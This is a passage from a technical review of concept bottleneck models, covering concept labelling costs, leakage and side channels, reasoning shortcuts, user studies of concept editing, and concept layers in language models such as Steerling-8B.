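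Concept labels can reduce the number of images a model needs. Koh's sequential model matched the standard network on X-rays with about a quarter of the data. Each X-ray needs eleven labels instead of one, so the total number of labels is about 2.75 times as high. This is worthwhile when X-rays are expensive and a doctor has to look at each one anyway.

Even human labels are often poor. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers. Of the ten datasets these papers used most, six have noisy concept labels and eight have partly subjective concepts. CUB, a set of bird photographs, has both problems and appears in 72 of the papers, so much of what researchers know about these models comes from it.

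Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from wrong concept labels by randomly flipping labels in CUB and AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, before training.

| Labels flipped | Bird accuracy | Animal accuracy | Bird accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 86.5% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 82.3% | 95.7% |
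| 40% | 4.0% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the encoder's average accuracy on bird concepts fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%, but with 112 concepts this raises the number of wrong values per photograph from about 4 to about 16. The errors were also concentrated in certain concepts. Accuracy was below 40%, worse than a coin toss, on the worst-affected 23% of concepts, which were mostly those with the largest weights in the predictor. The last column shows that bad labels harm the predictor as well, since giving it perfect concept values no longer corrects the answer. Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so random flipping is a stress test and doesn't estimate the error in any actual dataset.

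Vision-language models remove most of the labelling cost. A language model typically proposes concepts from the class names ("a long orange beak"), and the vision-language model scores every image against every phrase. The accuracy of these labels is harder to assess because developers mostly use them where no human labels exist. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared machine labels with expert labels where both were available and found that they differ considerably on some tasks.

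In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) classify images from written captions instead of a fixed list of concepts. On most datasets, a multimodal language model writes five captions for each image, prompted to describe colours, shapes, parts and textures. A filter replaces class and group names with neutral words such as "the object". A second language model learns to classify the captions without access to the image, and the system averages its scores over the five captions. To produce a ranked list of concepts for each class, Cagliyan and colleagues then delete phrases from the captions and measure how far the score for the correct class drops.

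This system scores 76.9% on birds, 93.7% on food and 84.2% on flowers. On food it slightly beats every concept model it was compared with, but on flowers the best competing model reaches 99.2%. Such comparisons are rough because the systems use different image encoders. The popular Label-Free CBM scores 58.6% on birds in Cagliyan's table and 74.3% in Tapli's.

The classifier that turns the readable caption into an answer is a deep network, and captions vary far too much for the exhaustive table in the previous section. The test of corrections is also weak. Cagliyan and colleagues took images from the 20 classes with the most errors and added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to each caption, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. They had to know the right answer to choose that phrase. The result shows that the text influences the classifier, but a real user would have to find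 the missing phrase by looking at the image.

### Concepts that depend on one another

An ordinary encoder estimates each concept separately. When a user corrects one concept, the others keep their old values, even if the correction makes them implausible. Koh and colleagues partly handled this by hand. Many bird attributes describe the same feature, so their simulated expert corrected all the wing colours at once.

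Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn links between concepts from data. Their encoder outputs a joint normal distribution over the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of all the concepts. The covariance matrix describes which concepts tend to rise and fall together. When a user fixes one concept, the model updates the rest with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution. For two concepts with equal variances and correlation ρ, a change of d in one log-odds shifts the other by ρ · d.

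A second knee, scored with the same weights as before, has narrowing at 0.2, spur at 0.1 and calcification at 0.1. Its score is −1.1, or "not severe". The radiologist sees calcification that the encoder missed and sets the value to 1. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the score rises to −0.2, which is still "not severe". If instead the model uses a correlation of 0.5 between calcification and narrowing, and treats the correction as 95% certainty, the log-odds of calcification go from −2.2 to 2.9, so the log-odds of narrowing rise by about 2.6. That raises narrowing from 20% to 77%, and with calcification at 1 the score is 1.5, or "severe".

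For a typical knee, one correction fixes both concepts. But if this patient has calcification without narrowing, a correct edit to one concept makes the other wrong and flips the answer. The user also can no longer predict an edit's effect from the weights alone, because it depends on the covariances between concepts, and 112 concepts have 6,216 pairs. Vandenhirtz and colleagues reported that corrections improved accuracy more than in ordinary bottleneck models, but they took the corrections from dataset labels, so the result is little evidence of how well corrections work when users make mistakes.

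Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, arrange the concepts in a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A formula computes each concept from its causes. When a user sets a concept, the model ignores that concept's causes and recomputes everything downstream. Suppose a driving model has an arrow from "rain" to "wet road". Setting "rain" to no makes a wet road less likely, but setting "wet road" to no leaves "rain" unchanged. In the stochastic model, editing either concept changes both.

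Which behaviour is appropriate depends on why the user changes a concept. A user who corrects a misread image supplies evidence, so changing the road from wet to dry should make rain less likely. But asking what the car would do on a covered stretch of road changes the situation, and the prediction of rain should stay the same. A causal graph handles the second case properly, but it ignores useful evidence if users mainly fix the encoder's mistakes.

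Several graph-based models need a relational graph as extra supervision, according to a table in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) instead learn the graph from data and scientific texts. This saves labour, but if an arrow in the learned graph is wrong, a user's correction will propagate to the wrong concepts.

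### Do people correct these models better?

Simulations usually ignore the time that corrections take. Skirzyński and colleagues propose subtracting this effort from a model's score. In their benchmark, the model answers the cases where its confidence is high, and a person checks a few concepts in the rest. The score is the share of cases the model handles minus the average share of concepts the person checks. One task is to validate Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 hold, so an encoder that gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently, rejects about 24% of valid boards. Checking two concepts on every board would lower the score by 2/27, or about 7 percentage points. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) reduces effort by storing past corrections, which the model can reuse on similar inputs.

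*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real users. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four levels of support and classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight. The models used only six concepts, but training the bird encoder still took 28,470 concept labels.

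| Support | Emails, people's accuracy | Birds, people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can edit | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts did not produce a statistically significant gain over showing only the answer on either task. People with editable concepts did only about three points better than the model would have alone. The clearest benefit was on emails that the model got wrong, where 68% of people's judgements were right when they saw fixed concepts, against 55% when they saw only the answer.

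People changed wrong concept values more often than correct ones. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones. Most wrong values therefore went uncorrected, whereas Koh's simulated radiologist fixed every value it checked. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

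Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts can beat the answer alone, but only after excluding the people who never edited. Accuracy on birds then rises to 86%, compared with 79% with the answer alone, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). The exclusion undoes the random assignment, since people who edit may be more careful anyway. They acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

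These studies measured whether people reach the right answer, whereas Barbiero and colleagues test whether people can predict the model's answer. Some earlier experiments found that concept explanations help people make that prediction, but the number of concepts matters. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) puts the practical limit at 32 concepts or fewer, and the standard bird model has 112.

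## Leakage, side channels and shortcuts in concept models

A concept model can predict its concepts accurately and answer correctly even when its answers don't follow from what the concepts mean. Suppose a driving model has only one concept, "green light", but must also stop for ambulances. Its encoder outputs 0.71 for a green light on a clear road and 0.62 for a green light with an ambulance approaching. Both values round to "yes", so the concept is right in both cases. But a task predictor that drives only when the value is above 0.65 will stop for the ambulance. This is leakage, where a concept value carries information about the answer that the concept's name doesn't cover.

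Alternatively, the designers could round the concept to 0 or 1 and give the predictor an extra number, which a separate network computes from the image. If that number signals the ambulance, the model has a side channel. A user who inspects the concepts would see that the light is green, but not why the car stops.

A reasoning shortcut can occur without either of these. Suppose a self-driving car uses the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", with a fixed rule to stop for either. If its encoder reports every pedestrian as a red light and vice versa, all the car's decisions are still correct. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes driving models that confuse these two concepts. The mistake matters when the two call for different behaviour, for example in a fire engine that may pass a red light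 but must not hit a pedestrian.

Rounding 0.62 and 0.71 to 1 would stop the leak, and replacing the extra number with a constant would close the side channel. Neither change would reveal the swapped concepts. To find them, someone has to compare the concept values with the images.

### The experiments that revealed leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained Koh's knee X-ray models with one concept instead of ten. They compared each model's root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade with that of an "oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of the same concept.

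| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept unit predicted the grade almost as well as ten, and far better than the true value of that concept could. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential and independent training largely avoid the problem. But in their results the sequential model also beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and tied on the other. Some of this advantage may be harmless, because a score can distinguish a large bone spur from a small one when the label doesn't.

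A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training does leak. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a dataset with no fours or fives. The true concept values are always "no", so they predict parity no better than guessing (50%). A predictor trained on the encoder's scores reached 69% accuracy, although the encoder was trained without parity labels. The score for "is a 4" depends on an image's distance from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also reflects how the other digits differ from one another. It correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main direction of variation among the images, and position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

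In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts held, but the model had labels for only two. Those two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise it has to be guessed. Predicting from them alone gives an AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counted as half) of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores carried nearly all the information needed about the missing concept. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not stop the leak, and the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

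Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but many bits together can still carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digit images.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a concepts-task leakage score, or CTL. For concept i it is

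CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; Y) − I(c_i; Y)] / H(Y))

where ĉ_i is the encoder's value, c_i the true value, and H(Y) the entropy of the answer. In the XOR task with equally likely inputs, the true value of "the first input is on" carries no information about the answer. Suppose the encoder gives this concept 0.62 or 0.71 when the input is on and 0.12 or 0.21 when it is off, with the higher number whenever XOR is 1. The value alone then determines the answer, and CTL is 1. A companion score, ICL, measures how much more information pairs of predicted concepts share than the true concepts do.

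These scores show differences that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured shapes, giving the concept labels ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When the researchers replaced every concept value with the true one, one model's answers stayed correct, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that of a predictor trained on true values. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

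They also found that leakage increased when concepts were missing (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when a linear predictor had to learn a non-linear task (in 7 of 9). A designer who chooses a linear predictor because people can read it may therefore get concept values that are harder to interpret.

A low CTL score does not prove that a model is free of leakage. CTL scores each concept separately, so it would miss two values that are uninformative on their own but together determine the answer, as the two inputs of XOR do. It also doesn't detect side channels. Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL for several designs, using one training run each. An energy-based concept model scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, because the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Estimates of mutual information also depend on the estimation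 method. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

### The cost of removing it

Ordinary training rewards a concept unit for predicting its concept but doesn't discourage it from encoding other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If every image with a green light produces the same value, that value can't show which of those images also contain an ambulance. In the earlier notation, the penalty pushes I(Z_j; X | C_j) towards zero for each unit Z_j and its concept C_j.

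To test this, they left some task-relevant attributes out of the concept set and measured how much the model's units reduced uncertainty about those attributes beyond what the concepts explain. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained with the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
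| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the penalty removed the leak completely but cut accuracy by three quarters. Two other designs, which restrict what reaches the predictor, scored about 24% on the same dataset, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy apparently came from information outside its concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points but barely reduced leakage. On birds, a weak penalty did not measurably lower accuracy, but it removed little of the leak.

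Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy should not count against their method, since it shows that predictions rely less on hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues instead that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate and few people will use it. The paper counts side channels as a form of leakage and calls leakage "benign" if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a user edits.

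The main evidence comes from a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it with an extra loss term for the error in its answer when all concepts are set to their true values. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. Its accuracy rose as a simulated user corrected concepts, which did not happen without the extra term. Averaged over the whole range of corrections, its accuracy was also higher than the bottleneck's. Both models used linear predictors. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared by two independently trained bottlenecks that differed only in their random seed.

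This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond well to corrections, but weaker evidence that a user can read the model's reasoning, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The unlabelled units must matter for many birds, because after several corrections the leaky model was more accurate than the independent bottleneck was with all 22 concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that with incomplete concepts no model can fully explain its predictions. But when a bottleneck without leakage misidentifies a bird, a user can still trace the error to the concept values it displays.

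### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, are a popular way to pass extra information alongside the concepts. For each concept i, the encoder computes a probability p_i and two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". The predictor receives the mixture

v_i = p_i · v_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) · v_i⁻

If a user sets p_i to 1, the predictor receives v_i⁺, which differs from image to image and can therefore carry almost any information about the image. Parisini and colleagues report that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves these models' accuracy essentially unchanged.

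Correcting concepts often improves these models' answers, partly because training randomly replaces some concept probabilities with the correct values. But Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, the vector for a concept's true state was more informative about the answer than the vector for its false state. A correction may therefore help by selecting the more informative vector, even if the predictor makes little use of the concept.

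Debot and Marra treat the vectors as a side channel and show that many designs share one probabilistic form:

p(y | x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

One network predicts the concepts c from the input x, another predicts the side channel z, and the task predictor combines them. In a concept embedding model, z consists of all the vector pairs. The encoder gives a single value for each of c and z, so the sum has only one term. In other designs, z is a few unnamed units or, in the concept memory reasoner, a choice of logic rule.

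Writing the models this way makes the side channel easy to switch off. In default mode, z depends on the image. In bottleneck mode, the model replaces p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image, so the image can affect the answer only through the concepts. One can compute p(z) by averaging p(z | x) over the training images, or learn it during training. For example, if the driving model's extra number is fixed at its average, the car can no longer respond to the ambulance.

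### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra define the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) as the proportion of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with the side channel on and off. If switching off the side channel changes 40 answers out of 100, SIS is 60%.

They state that an SIS of 60% measured on 1,000 test examples has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%. The interval should be wider. The bound they use, Hoeffding's inequality, says that the chance of an error of at least ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²) for n examples. Setting this to 0.05 gives

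ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 0.043 for n = 1,000

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. Guaranteeing an error below two points in this way takes about 4,600 examples.

SIS can also be high simply because a model gives the same answer to most inputs in both modes. If it answers "no" to 95% of inputs in each mode, the modes must agree at least 90% of the time. Debot and Marra use a stricter version of the score on their most imbalanced task. The score also doesn't detect leakage, because a soft concept value can still carry hidden information in bottleneck mode. Debot and Marra avoid this in their experiments by rounding the concept values.

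SIS jumps whenever an answer flips, so it is unsuitable for gradient training. The training penalty is instead a smooth measure of how much the two modes' answer probabilities differ. A weight β sets the penalty's strength, and with β = 0 the model trains for accuracy as usual.

They tested five designs on two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of faces. The models had to use concepts such as blond hair to predict whether each face was labelled male, young or attractive, though these concepts don't fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts (which digit each image shows) are enough to determine the sum.

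Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even on MNIST-Addition with predictors that could have used the concepts alone. With the penalty, these predictors stayed highly accurate there without relying on the side channel. Two earlier methods for encouraging concept use raised SIS less. On CelebA, the most accurate linear model without the penalty scored 84.94%, and many of the largest weights in its predictor for "young" were on unnamed units. The most accurate linear model with the penalty scored 84.75% and had large weights on concepts such as grey hair. Raising SIS further generally lowered accuracy on CelebA.

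### Complete concepts with a simple predictor

The linear models did much worse on MNIST-Addition. They were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate, even though the concepts contain all the information needed for the task.

Debot and Marra explain this with XOR. The concepts are "the first input is on" and "the second input is on". Together they determine the answer, but no linear predictor can compute XOR from them. With a side channel, the model can compute two more quantities, "only the first is on" and "only the second is on", and add them to get the answer. These are the two hidden activations in the XOR network at the start of this report. The side channel adds no information beyond the concepts, but it does the part of the computation that the linear predictor can't.

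A linear predictor with a threshold can get at most three of XOR's four rows right. If all four are equally likely, a model that is always correct in default mode therefore has an SIS of at most 75%, and no penalty can raise it above that without causing errors. The designer can instead allow a more complex predictor or add "the inputs differ" as a concept. Debot and Marra distinguish functional interpretability, where a person can read the predictor's formula, from representation interpretability, where every quantity in the formula has a human meaning. Simplifying the formula can make it harder to keep every quantity meaningful.

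### When reasoning shortcuts can be ruled out

Researchers first studied reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural encoder with logical rules and usually learn their concepts from final answers alone. These answers can be correct even when the concepts are wrong. For example, a car that follows the rule "stop for a red light or a pedestrian" can face four possible scenes. When neither is present, the encoder must report neither, or the car will stop unnecessarily. In each of the other three scenes, the encoder can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the car will still stop. So 3³ = 27 possible encoders lead to perfect answers, but only one identifies both concepts correctly in every scene.

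*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) calls a set of concept assignments that are equally consistent with the answers a confusion set. Ideally, the encoder should spread its probability evenly over this set. If it predicts each concept independently, as is common, it puts most of its probability on one assignment without evidence for it, so a concept value of 0.99 may reflect an arbitrary choice.

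Bortolotti and colleagues study the harder case in which the model learns the predictor as well. Suppose the model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and in every training pair with one odd and one even digit, the odd digit comes first. The encoder can map even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, and the predictor can subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 instead of 1 when an even digit is followed by an odd one.

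They derive conditions under which training must recover the intended concepts and rule, assuming that the input unambiguously reveals the true concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. They then count the deterministic encoder–predictor pairs that fit the training data perfectly but have the wrong meaning. If there are none, probabilistic shortcuts are impossible too, because Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under mild assumptions, the best-fitting encoders are all mixtures of deterministic ones.

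The definition of "intended" allows an encoder to reorder or relabel concepts as long as the predictor compensates. In this setting concepts have no names until a user matches them to labels, so an encoder that swaps the concepts for red lights and pedestrians counts as correct. If a dashboard showed these concepts under fixed names, the same encoder would mislead the driver.

Eliminating the other encoders in the driving example takes more supervision:

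| What the training adds | Encoders that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a red light | 9 |
| Labels also for scenes with only a pedestrian | 3 |
| Labels also for scenes with both | 1 |
| No concept labels, but a second task: "stop only for pedestrians" | 4 |

These counts assume that the encoder treats all scenes of one kind alike. If the architecture lets each concept depend on only one real-world factor, only the correct encoder and the swapped one fit the original rule, and labelled scenes with only a red light are enough to tell them apart.

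Few real tasks are small enough that we can count their shortcuts by hand, and the number of shortcuts can grow exponentially. In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, existing remedies often failed to recover the intended concepts and rule, even when combined.

### What a user can infer from a concept value

Suppose a model displays "bone spur: 0.9" next to a grade of severe arthritis. If researchers have compared its encoder's outputs with doctors' labels on similar X-rays, the user can judge from the measured accuracy how far to trust that the knee has a spur. If the model learned its concepts only from final grades, the number is no evidence of a spur, however high it is.

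Even if the spur's displayed value is accurate, the spur may not have contributed to the grade. In a model with rounded concepts and no side channel, the user can calculate the grade from the displayed values and the predictor's formula. If there is a side channel, the user can run the model in bottleneck mode on the same X-ray. If the grade changes, the displayed concepts don't account for the original answer. An unchanged grade shows that they are enough to produce that answer, although the model may have reached it another way in default mode.

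Editing a soft value is riskier than reading it, because the edit also overwrites whatever else the value encodes. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

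## Concept layers in language models

The bottleneck models in the earlier sections choose among a few hundred answers at most. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and the choice can depend on topic, grammar, tone or the spelling of a name. No list of named concepts covers all of that, so most designs with a concept layer also have a side channel.

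In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) sort readable designs into five families, based on simple functions, named concepts, separable representations, distinct modules or sparse connections. They count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. A model with a side channel can still qualify, though they consider the side channel a partial sacrifice of fidelity. They note that most of these designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

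### Splitting the hidden state

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Its output layer has a vector W_y of the same length for each token y. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product h · W_y. The softmax function then converts all the scores into probabilities.

A concept layer sits between the hidden state and these scores. A small network reads h and gives each concept i an activation k_i, usually between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector K_i. The layer then writes the hidden state as

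h = Σ_i k_i K_i + ε

where the residual ε is whatever the concepts leave over. Because a dot product is linear, the score splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = Σ_i k_i (K_i · W_y) + ε · W_y

Each term is exactly what one concept adds to the score. If a ReLU came after the sum, one concept's effect could depend on the others, and there would be no unique way to divide the score among the concepts.

Suppose the text so far is "The surgeon picked up her", the hidden state has two numbers, and the output vectors are (1, 1) for "scalpel" and (−1, 1) for "guitar".

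| Concept | Activation | Vector | Adds to "scalpel" | Adds to "guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgery | 0.9 | (2, 0) | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| music | 0.1 | (−2, 1) | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| hand-held object | 0.5 | (0, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| residual | | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| **score** | | | **2.5** | **−0.1** |

If these are the only two candidates, "scalpel" has a probability of 93%. Setting "surgery" to 0 changes the scores to 0.7 and 1.7, which lowers that probability to 27%. "Hand-held object" adds 1 to each score but doesn't affect the choice between the two words, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The contributions are therefore exact for scores but not for probabilities.

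When a trained model keeps its whole residual, the concept layer rewrites the hidden state exactly, even if the concepts are meaningless. If the small network had given "surgery" an activation of 0.2, the residual would have grown by 0.7 × (2, 0), and both scores would have stayed the same. Editing a concept's activation changes the output only because the user keeps the residual fixed. Training determines how much of the prediction the concepts account for and whether they match their names.

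### How Steerling-8B learns its concepts

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is the largest test of this design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, 1.2 trillion in pretraining and 150 billion in a later "mid-training" phase. Most language models are autoregressive, writing strictly from left to right, but Steerling is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the predictions it is most confident in, before moving to the next block.

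The model's hidden state is the sum of about 33,000 labelled concepts, 100,000 unlabelled "discovered" concepts, and a residual. From mid-training onward, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts can be active at each token.

The labels come from an automated pipeline called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, and Atlas grouped the tags into concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. In a pilot study, people rated how well various names fit lists of words that are unusually common in each concept's passages. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names taken from similar concepts. So the names suit the word lists, but the study didn't test whether Steerling's activations track the concepts.

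Training adds three penalties to the usual loss for predicting tokens. The concept loss compares the activations with Atlas's labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

k_passage = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Activations of 0.5 at three tokens and 0 elsewhere give 87.5%. During training, the product covers only tokens that the model has to fill in. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct labelled concepts. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the labelled and discovered parts. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so the model can't rely on it too heavily.

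To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues at first replaced every labelled activation with its true label before it reached the output layer. They lowered the replacement rate to one half during pretraining and to zero by the end of mid-training. After that, only the model's own estimates reach the output layer, so replacement no longer limits leakage.

### What the four measures capture

Madsen and colleagues track interpretability with four numbers.

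| Measure | Better when | After pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: error in detecting labelled concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss: linear overlap of labelled and discovered parts | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution: share of the score from concepts | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment: match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours, out of 5 | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 |

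A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects its concepts, because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If each passage had ten labels spread evenly over the concepts, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept its average rate would score about 0.003. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also reports an AUC of 96.2%, which is better evidence.

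Concept contribution is the sum of the sizes of the labelled and discovered terms, divided by that sum plus the size of the residual. A concept contribution of 0.876 could therefore come mostly from discovered concepts, which have no verified meaning. Terms that cancel each other also inflate it. If the labelled concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 9, and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 0.95, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

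Guide Labs reports that removing the residual, a more direct test, had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when it compared 1-billion-parameter models trained with and without a residual, the loss of capability without one was large enough that the company kept the residual in Steerling.

A language model rates concept alignment by comparing each concept's name and description with the tokens its vector favours most. None of the four measures would detect leakage, such as information about gender in the activation for "sports", an example Madsen and colleagues give.

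### A fixed offset or a growing tax?

Guide Labs mainly claims that this kind of interpretability adds a small overhead that stays fixed as the model grows. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained small autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, on the same data. They trained each of these four families at four compute budgets spanning three orders of magnitude, with four to six model sizes per budget. They estimated the loss at the best model size for each budget, then fitted a power law, loss = a · C^α, where C is training compute. A more negative α means that loss falls faster as compute increases.

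| Model type | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The technical report describes a "small, fixed per-backbone offset" in these exponents, which is 0.010 for autoregressive models and 0.019 for diffusion models. Guide Labs' June summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), instead describes the same slope and a constant gap in loss. These are different claims, because power laws with different exponents can't stay a constant distance apart. According to the fits, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the ratio of the concept model's loss to the ordinary model's by about 7% for autoregressive models and 12% for diffusion models.

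The penalty therefore seems to shrink rather than grow over the tested range. But Madsen and colleagues suspect that the steeper slope is partly an artefact of using the same size concept library in every model. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million scale and 4% in Steerling, which handicaps the smallest concept models but barely affects larger ones. Once this handicap becomes negligible, the remaining penalty could stay constant or grow, and the small runs can't show which.

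Guide Labs extrapolated its fits over three orders of magnitude of compute and predicted Steerling's loss to within 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). This is useful for planning a training run, but the forecast is for a concept model. Measuring how much concepts worsen performance at this scale would require an otherwise identical model without them. Guide Labs instead compares Steerling with other developers' models, none newer than early 2025.

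| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

Guide Labs says Steerling scores within about 10% of the other models on average, but that average includes two older models that Steerling beats. LLaDA, the other diffusion model, scores ten points higher with about twice the compute. After instruction tuning, which trains models to answer requests, LLaDA averaged 54.7 on six benchmarks and Steerling averaged 33.6. The concept module may not be the reason for the gap, since Steerling saw little mathematics and code in pretraining. Without a matched model for comparison, the module's effect can't be separated from the effect of the data.

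The developer also claims that interpretability improves with scale. In the small runs, all four measures improved with compute for both model types, and forecasts for Steerling were close on three of them. On the fourth, the independence loss, Steerling's actual value was 1.55. That is better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit to compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second fit, which treats parameters and tokens separately and explains more of the variation.

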